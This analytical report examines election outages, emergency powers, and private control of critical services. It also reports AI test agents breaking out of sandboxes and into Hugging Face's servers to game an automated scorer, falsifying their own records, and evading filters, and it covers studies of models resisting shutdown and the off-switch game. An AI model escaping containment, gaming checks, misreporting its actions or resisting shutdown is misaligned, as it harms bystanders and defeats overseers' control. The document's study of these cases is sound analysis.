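Research on weather gives a rough idea of how large a drop in turnout is plausible. The political scientists Brad Gomez, Thomas Hansford and George Krause studied American presidential elections from 1948 to 2000 and found that an inch of rain lowered turnout, measured as a share of everyone who could vote, by slightly less than one percentage point. If six in ten eligible people in the city normally vote, turnout would have to fall by ten points to erase the candidate's lead. A one-point fall would reduce her lead by about 2,000 votes, which would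 not change the result. A shift of that size could have changed the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. The researchers estimated that Al Gore might have won the state if the day had been dry.

A long blackout would probably keep more voters at home than rain does, but officials can limit the drop in turnout. Hurricane Michael struck the Florida panhandle less than a month before the 2018 midterms. Kevin Morris and Peter Miller studied the election there and attributed much of the fall in turnout to polling place closures, which meant many voters had to travel farther.

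The calculation assumes that the outage deters both candidates' supporters equally. If it kept only the leading candidate's supporters at home, 20,000 of them, or 5% of the city's expected voters, would be enough. An attacker would also have to pick the right city, because an outage in her opponent's stronghold would widen her lead. An outage could change the result only in a close race, and forecasters often cannot tell which races will be close enough.

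An outage can still cast doubt on a result that it did not change. If the candidate narrowly loses after the blackout, neither she nor the winner can prove who would have won without it, because nobody can count the people it kept from voting.

### The American midterms of November 2026

Press reports on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 mention no outage that stopped voting on a large scale or changed a result. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reports that people voted without widespread disruption, and Huseman's *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (2026) reports few major problems.

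The power failure that drew most attention came the day before Election Day, when Maricopa County, Arizona, temporarily closed two vote centres because of "power related issues" and sent voters to others nearby. This account comes from a county notice reproduced in *Scott Presler Says This Post on Why AZ Polling Places Suddenly Closed* (2026), a post on the partisan website Twitchy. On Election Day, ballot scanners in Westchester County, New York, did not accept ballots. KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues* attributes this to a program update made after staff had first prepared and tested the equipment. Poll workers stored the ballots in emergency bags, and voting continued.

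Bad weather caused more trouble than computers did. Officials in Florida and Utah used exceptional powers to keep the election going. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, declared an emergency on 2 November that let flooded counties move their polling places with the secretary of state's permission, and voters in seven counties had to go to new addresses, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). In rural San Juan County, Utah, officials let people vote electronically because some might not be able to reach a polling place, according to The Korea Times' *US Election Day arrives after surge in early voting* (2026).

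KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026) reports that Washington State blocked a cyberattack on its online map of ballot boxes. *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes five spikes in traffic to a state's drop-box locator, which may be the same episode. A successful attack of this kind would make ballot boxes harder to find but would not affect the ballots in them.

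More than 61 million people had voted before election day, and David Becker of the Center for Election Innovation and Research suggested to reporters that this helped the day go smoothly. Early voting also limits what an attacker can achieve, because a blackout on the last day cannot keep away people who have already voted. Still, officials had to handle only ordinary faults and floods on 3 November, so the day did not show how they would cope if a whole city lost power. The failures at banks, airlines and government agencies came more than a week later.

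### Trust after a cyberattack

Even if an outage changes no votes, it might reduce people's trust in their government or their elections. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of trust.

Shandler and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each voter to watch a realistic but fictional news report about a cyberattack on election systems, a similar report about an attack on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or a neutral report. Reports of attacks lowered trust in the election, even when the attack had nothing to do with voting. Belief in the accuracy of the count fell almost twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by mail. This is the most direct evidence that an outage could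 damage confidence in an election, but it comes from an essay written while the study was under peer review. The essay also gives no effect size on a stated scale and doesn't report how long the effect lasted.

However, *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti, 2024) found that simulated attacks on critical infrastructure did not lower trust in the government's ability to protect people in any of the three countries studied. The participants were 607 people in the United States, 594 in Britain and 627 in Israel. In the United States, trust rose because the attacks made people angry.

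A third result comes from a real attack, in which ransomware disabled computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in September 2020. Within weeks, researchers asked 707 residents of the surrounding state how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 6, that the government could prevent cyberattacks. The researchers matched respondents who knew of the attack with similar people who did not, and found that confidence was about 0.2 points lower among those who knew, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.37 points. Matching also cannot rule out that people who follow the news differ from others in ways the survey missed.

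The researchers said confidence dropped because dread, which lowers it, outweighed anger, which raises it. But by their own estimates, dread lowered confidence by about 0.06 points and anger raised it by about 0.07. The two nearly cancelled out, so something else must account for most of the drop. The researchers also found that people who knew more about the incident felt less dread. Gomez and Shandler, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, therefore advise leaders to release more information after an attack, even though the early facts are uncertain.

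A fifth of a point is a small change, and it concerns views on whether the state can stop hackers. After a hospital is hacked, a citizen who concludes that the government is bad at cybersecurity may be right, and can vote accordingly. It would be more serious if people stopped accepting election results or began to want a ruler who ignores the courts, but the Düsseldorf survey did not measure either.

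*Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same Israelis before and after a cyberattack on a hospital and found that they tended to interpret the attack in line with their existing beliefs. An outage may therefore deepen existing distrust more than it creates new distrust. Shandler is an author of all four studies, so other groups need to replicate them before the size of the effects is given much weight.

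### Emergency powers and the direction of cause

During a long outage, a government may need powers it normally lacks, for example to ration fuel or impose a curfew. The danger is that it keeps these powers afterwards or uses them against its opponents.

The most cited evidence comes from Lührmann and Rooney (2020). *Autocratization by Decree* studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a democracy with, say, a 2% risk of starting to erode in a normal year would have a 3.5% risk under an emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries over the same years, so the estimate probably depends a good deal on how the researchers set up their model.

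Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains the earlier result. Experts' ratings of countries showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. The article argues that an emergency lets a leader gather power while appearing to respect the constitution. Its main example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

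Turkey also shows how hard it is to separate cause from effect. The emergency may have made the purge possible, or a president who already wanted a purge may have taken advantage of the coup attempt. A crisis as severe as a coup can also damage a democracy whatever the government declares. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development and inequality, but such controls cannot account for a leader's intentions. They compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom and may also make the patient worse, and that is a fair summary of what the data can support.

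Other research suggests that the danger depends on the type of emergency and the country's institutions. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, examined emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made events inside the country were. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. Neumayer (2013), in *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, examined periods when governments had formally announced the suspension of some treaty rights. Autocracies violated rights more in these periods, while democracies showed no statistically significant change. But Neumayer measured human rights violations, and a government can weaken its courts and parliament without increasing those violations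 much.

The same grid failure would fall into Peltz's safer group if a storm caused it and into the more dangerous group if a domestic saboteur did. A failure caused by a foreign hacker fits neither group well. Since the public usually can't check the cause for weeks, a leader who wants exceptional powers has a reason to call an accident an attack.

Governments can also expand their powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute argues that India's government came to rule by undeclared decree through a long series of presidential orders. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism might weaken a democracy more through a larger repressive apparatus and populist politics than through emergency powers. If the same is true of attacks on infrastructure, the lasting harm might come from ordinary laws passed in the months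 afterwards, which a count of declared emergencies would miss.

### Why the damage often fades

Attacks from outside can unite a country. President Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. Such solidarity makes an attacker less likely to turn citizens against their government by cutting off their electricity. But it also weakens scrutiny of the government. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks, and some of its powers lasted for well over a decade.

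Ukraine is the hardest test of whether a democracy can withstand the loss of services. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly caused blackouts far worse than those hackers caused in 2015 and 2016, yet parliament has kept passing laws and the courts have kept hearing cases. In July 2025, parliament stripped two anti-corruption bodies of their independence. Thousands of people protested despite the war, and parliament restored the bodies' independence nine days after removing it.

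Ukraine postponed its national elections under a martial law statute that predates the full-scale invasion of 2022. Parliament has to renew martial law every few months. The main reasons for the delay were occupied territory, soldiers at the front and the danger that polling places would be bombed, not the lack of electricity. The postponement was lawful but had no fixed end, unlike New York's two-week delay, so voters had to rely on parliament and public pressure to end it.

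An invaded country may also be unusually united. If half the voters suspected their own government of causing a blackout, they would hardly rally behind it and might not accept a postponed election. American courts blocked several of the Trump administration's efforts to influence the 2026 midterms, which shows the importance of institutions that a suspect government doesn't control. An outage would be most dangerous in a close race with no paper ballots, if the officials responsible for repairing the damage would benefit from not repairing it.

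### Sabotage that never happened

Participants in the experiment by Shandler and colleagues lost trust after watching invented news reports of attacks, so a believable claim of sabotage may do some of the damage of real sabotage. Such a claim is also much easier to produce, because the accuser needs no access to a network and can wait for an ordinary fault to occur somewhere convenient. Officials may then need days to establish what went wrong.

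Several such faults prompted accusations in November 2026. After Maricopa County announced its two closures, some people on social media alleged a plot against Republican areas, and one predicted mass power cuts on election day. Equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims of Democratic interference, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). UA.News reported that some residents of Fulton County, Georgia, received fraudulent text messages about changed polling places. Such messages can keep people from voting, as a blackout can, but they would have to fool a great many people to change the result unless the race was very close.

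Such claims lower confidence even when they are baseless. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* describes a national survey experiment after the 2018 midterms. People who read unfounded allegations of fraud became less confident in elections, especially Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore their confidence. But their support for democracy did not fall. People may therefore distrust a particular election while still wanting elections, which leaves officials a chance to regain their trust.

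Corrections may work better when they come from someone who could have gained from a false claim. NPR reports that when the scanners failed in Westchester, the Republican and the Democrat running in the most competitive district there both told voters not to be deterred. The Republican, Mike Lawler, promised on social media that officials would count every ballot. Republican voters had more reason to believe him than to believe a Democratic county executive, though nobody measured whether they found him more credible.

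## AI agents that act outside their instructions

In the attacks described so far, including the break-in at Monterrey's water utility, a person decided to attack and used AI as a tool. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. If that happened at a power company, there would be no hacker to arrest or deter, and the agents' owner might not know that the agents were responsible.

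An AI system can cause harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. In misuse, a person directs the harm. An accident results from an operator's error, such as connecting a test to a live network. In loss of control, human oversight of the system fails. Catching the attacker can end a case of misuse, and correcting a setting can prevent a repeat of an accident, but neither helps much against an agent that bypasses correct settings.

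One way to distinguish misuse, accidents and loss of control is to ask whether the system could have caused the harm while following its instructions. If it could, the case is misuse if the person giving the instructions intended the harm, and an accident if they did not. If the system had to depart from its instructions, people had lost control of it, at least for a while. Monterrey was misuse even though Claude identified the industrial server on its own, because the attacker had broken into the network and then asked Claude to survey it. Real cases are often mixed, since an operator's error can make it possible for an agent to depart from its instructions.

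### What the agents did at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking.

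Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could have exploited the flaw in question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents could discuss them by leaving messages on a shared service that supplied software packages. The service also gave them a way onto the internet. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased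 research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, mostly in search of information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first day instead of breaking into Hugging Face.

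According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but did neither because it judged this too risky, though it kept using stolen credentials. More than 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack.

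The instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw, so the intrusion was a loss of control in the broad sense. It also involved some operator error, since OpenAI had set impossible tasks and given supposedly isolated agents a shared service. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition because the companies were able to regain control.

### Who noticed, and when

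Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the activity. The company cut the intruders off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were or which model ran them.

The attack had already weakened when Hugging Face cut off the agents and ended the intrusion. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. It does not know why so many stopped at once, so the busiest phase may have ended for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences.

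OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after they had lost their access. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The discovery came nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face had by then gone to the police. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

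Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to act sooner. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the package service with administrator rights, and took it offline. They closed the gaps they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. The managers who handled the July incident did not know about the message board.

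OpenAI had the machines and the authority to halt the test throughout these weeks. Perez asks what evidence is enough to justify a stop. At OpenAI, much of that evidence existed but had not reached the decision-makers. Shutting everything down then took longer than finding the cause. OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also delayed other training runs.

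OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That may well be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, and recognising the same behaviour a second time is easier than detecting something new.

### What outsiders could check

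METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and one was added at OpenAI's request. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the main model, and the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

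The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the agents' records, because there were about 1,300, most of them extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had lied.

At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created about their own actions. All the ones METR found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the automated scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but a false record could mislead an engineer just as easily, and an engineer deciding whether to stop an agent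 will often have little other evidence.

### From a software company to a power company

The intrusion shows that agents can reach working servers at a company with its own security staff and gain permissions that would let them cause an outage. Hugging Face's public service stayed up partly because at least one agent that could have deleted machines did not delete them. A utility could not count on the same outcome. Like Hugging Face, it would not know where the agents came from, so it would not know which developer to call, even if that developer could halt them in minutes.

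The case is weaker evidence about attacks on industrial equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agents attacked the kinds of software they had encountered in training and testing, and nothing they did at Hugging Face required knowledge of industrial equipment. They also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, and the model behind most of the activity was never intended for release. Ordinary commercial agents could carry out a similar intrusion only if those safeguards also failed.

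When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A water company that relied solely on a hosted model might be unable to use it during an attack, even though nobody had decided to cut the company off.

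The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies, not just at OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

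A misconfigured test is an operator's error, so these breaches are closer to accidents than OpenAI's is. If a company tells a model to attack a practice target and mistakenly connects it to a real one, the model can do damage while following its instructions. The incident becomes a loss of control if the model recognises that the target is real and off limits but carries on. The damage to the organisation attacked is the same either way. The breaches show that a test can harm bystanders who know nothing about it, but on their own they are weak evidence that models will evade control.

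### The off-switch game

None of these cases required an agent to resist a person who was trying to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) explains when a machine would have a reason to resist being stopped. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but isn't certain whether a human would want it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

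Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off-switch alone, because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot does not.

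If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 - e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 - 10e. At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If e is higher than 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If it believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, it should defer to the human if e, the human's probability of being wrong, is less than 1 - p, its own probability of being wrong.

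| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an error-free human | Human error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right has a reason to override anyone who errs more than one time in a hundred, even if its confidence is misplaced. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) showed that a robot with a mistaken model of human values can have a reason to ignore a shutdown command.

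The calculation also assumes that waiting has no downside, that the human is equally likely to err in either direction and, most importantly, that the robot cares only about what is good for the human. Suppose instead that the robot cares only about finishing a task. Finishing is worth 10 to it, and it expects the human to stop it four times in ten. Waiting is then worth 6 and disabling the switch is worth 10. The robot would disable the switch even if the human were always right, because it doesn't care whether stopping would be better for the human. The agents at Hugging Face looked more like this second robot. They noted that the attack was out of scope and continued because it might help them with the scorer.

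The main objection is that real models may not reason in either of these ways. Developers train a language model on text and then reward it for certain behaviour, rather than giving it a table of payoffs, and what it does can change with the wording of a request. The game is useful for design because it shows what an ideal decision-maker with a given goal would do, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will resist.

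METR also describes some of the July agents agreeing to experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. A simple drive for survival would not explain this, although many of these agents had already concluded that they could no longer score and so had little to lose. In these cases the greater risk came from what the agents would do for the group, since they were not protecting themselves from being switched off.

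### Do models comply with shutdown?

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. In results published in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction.

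Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed what this meant. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they argued that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had prioritized the problems. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took precedence, the models they tested stopped resisting. On this reading, the models had resisted because they were trying too hard to finish their work, and the experiment showed no sign that they valued their own survival.

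Palisade then ran a much larger set of tests. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Clearer instructions generally helped, which supports the DeepMind researchers, but some models still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, up to 97% of the time in one setting. The models were also less likely to obey when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's request. A company would naturally put a rule about shutdown there.

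Both sides may be right about different models. The results vary so much with the model and the wording that no single percentage describes how AI systems respond to being switched off. The tasks were also artificial, and the models were older than those involved at Hugging Face. A hospital trying to stop a faulty prescribing agent would at first care little whether the agent was protecting itself or had misread its priorities, but the difference would affect the repair. Better wording can fix a conflict between instructions, whereas an agent that pursues its goal regardless of its instructions has to be stopped from outside. The July agents had a clear instruction to use only the intended flaw, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face anyway.

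## Companies that can cut off services the public depends on

When an agent ignores its instructions, someone else has to stop it, and for most frontier models the company that runs the servers is best placed to do so. That company can also stop agents that are working properly, for instance to win a dispute over fees.

A company has private control over a public function if it can withdraw a service the function needs, users cannot get a substitute in time, and no public body can compel the company to continue. An electricity supplier can usually cut off its customers, who have no quick substitute, but its licence normally obliges it to keep the power on. Satellite networks, cloud software and AI models have become nearly as important to some users, but their providers usually have no such duty.

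### Starlink over Kherson

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Ukraine's army came to rely on it in 2022, after a cyberattack disrupted another satellite operator. Western officials blamed Russia for the attack.

Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (Reuters investigation published in the Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Troops lost communications, surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later took the town.

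SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the reported order, exactly when he gave it, or how long the outage lasted. People on the Ukrainian side separately described losing service, which supports the claim of an outage, but the claim that Musk ordered it still depends on the three anonymous sources.

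In a better-known case, Musk declined to extend coverage to Crimea, whereas in Kherson, if Reuters is right, he removed coverage that soldiers were using in battle. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography said Musk had switched off coverage in Crimea to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

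By Reuters' account, Kherson meets all three conditions for private control. The troops had no substitute that day, and Ukraine could not compel an American company to restore the signal. Washington had more influence over SpaceX, but Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon got few explanations. The three sources believed Musk feared, as some senior American officials did, that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. His fear may have been reasonable, but voters in either country had no way to hold him responsible for acting on it.

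The United States depends on SpaceX too. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice to end a contract. The American government could at least have sued over that contract, or tried to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private production for national defence.

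### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout, so it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disabled the official's account.

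Khan found another email provider, so this cutoff did not give Microsoft control over the court's work. If Microsoft had cut off the whole court, its services would have been much harder to replace, because changing a court's office software takes months. In October 2025, the court said it would move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a package developed for German public bodies.

US sanctions law can forbid American companies to serve a sanctioned person, so Microsoft's foreign customers depend on the US government as well as on Microsoft. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend their cloud services, but this helps them only if Microsoft wins.

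Microsoft also suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner in July 2025. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff, before any ruling. It is uncertain how much the lawsuit mattered, but Nayara could at least challenge the cutoff in a court in its own country.

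### AI customers cut off for business or politics

AI developers already cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes programming software, and press reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to end access for Cursor, another programming tool, because SpaceX had bought it. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, about eleven weeks later.

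Neither case threatened a public function, because programmers can switch to another model fairly easily. A hospital that had tested only one model would struggle to switch in eleven weeks and could not do it in five days.

Developers also cut off customers for geopolitical reasons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says that Anthropic, which he runs, acted against its short-term interest by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. This was a foreign-policy decision by a private company, though one that many American officials would approve of.

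These cases show that developers hold the working off-switch for most frontier models. Governments normally have to act through them, as the United States did with its June 2026 export-control order. The cloud companies that own the servers could also cut the power. Developers lose this control over open-weight models and over copies delivered to a customer's own secure systems.

### Pauses that no authority ordered

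In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents of agents probing American government websites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved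 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This came a month after Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its models.

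The companies made these decisions themselves, mostly on evidence from their own tests and records. METR and Redwood had examined the agents' behaviour in July, but their investigation could not confirm that training stopped in August or September. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear in October, but they had to rely largely on company statements to know whether a training run had halted. OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming, which was confidence that it had additional safeguards. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so OpenAI had apparently resumed at least some of the work.

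The pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but weaker evidence that it would switch off a model customers depend on. They mainly affected training, internal work and future products, and customers could generally keep using the models they already had.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this unconditional pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual argument for such a change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the change also makes the decision to stop depend on how fast rivals are moving, which is not a measure of how dangerous the model is.

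In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could check whether a company had really paused, but the commitment does not require either company to pause.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its limits on the department's use of the model and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate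 without human control.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, since the government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence but said that current models were too unreliable for them.

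Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without its limits on use. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the Department of War move to another supplier.

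The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. Some agencies blocked Claude that same day, so the government imposed on itself the kind of sudden loss of service that people fear from companies. On 2 March, the health department was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

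Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could actually switch off

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government's lawyers spoke of an "operational veto" through a "remote kill switch", according to Courthouse News. But the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see the department's prompts. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

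Anthropic therefore could not shut off those copies of Claude, but it kept some influence over what they would do. It trains each new version, and a model trained to refuse certain tasks may refuse them in the field without further action by the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government gave up its claim about post-deployment manipulation, and that the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training and possible updates. The department tests each version before using it, which would catch some unwanted refusals but probably not all.

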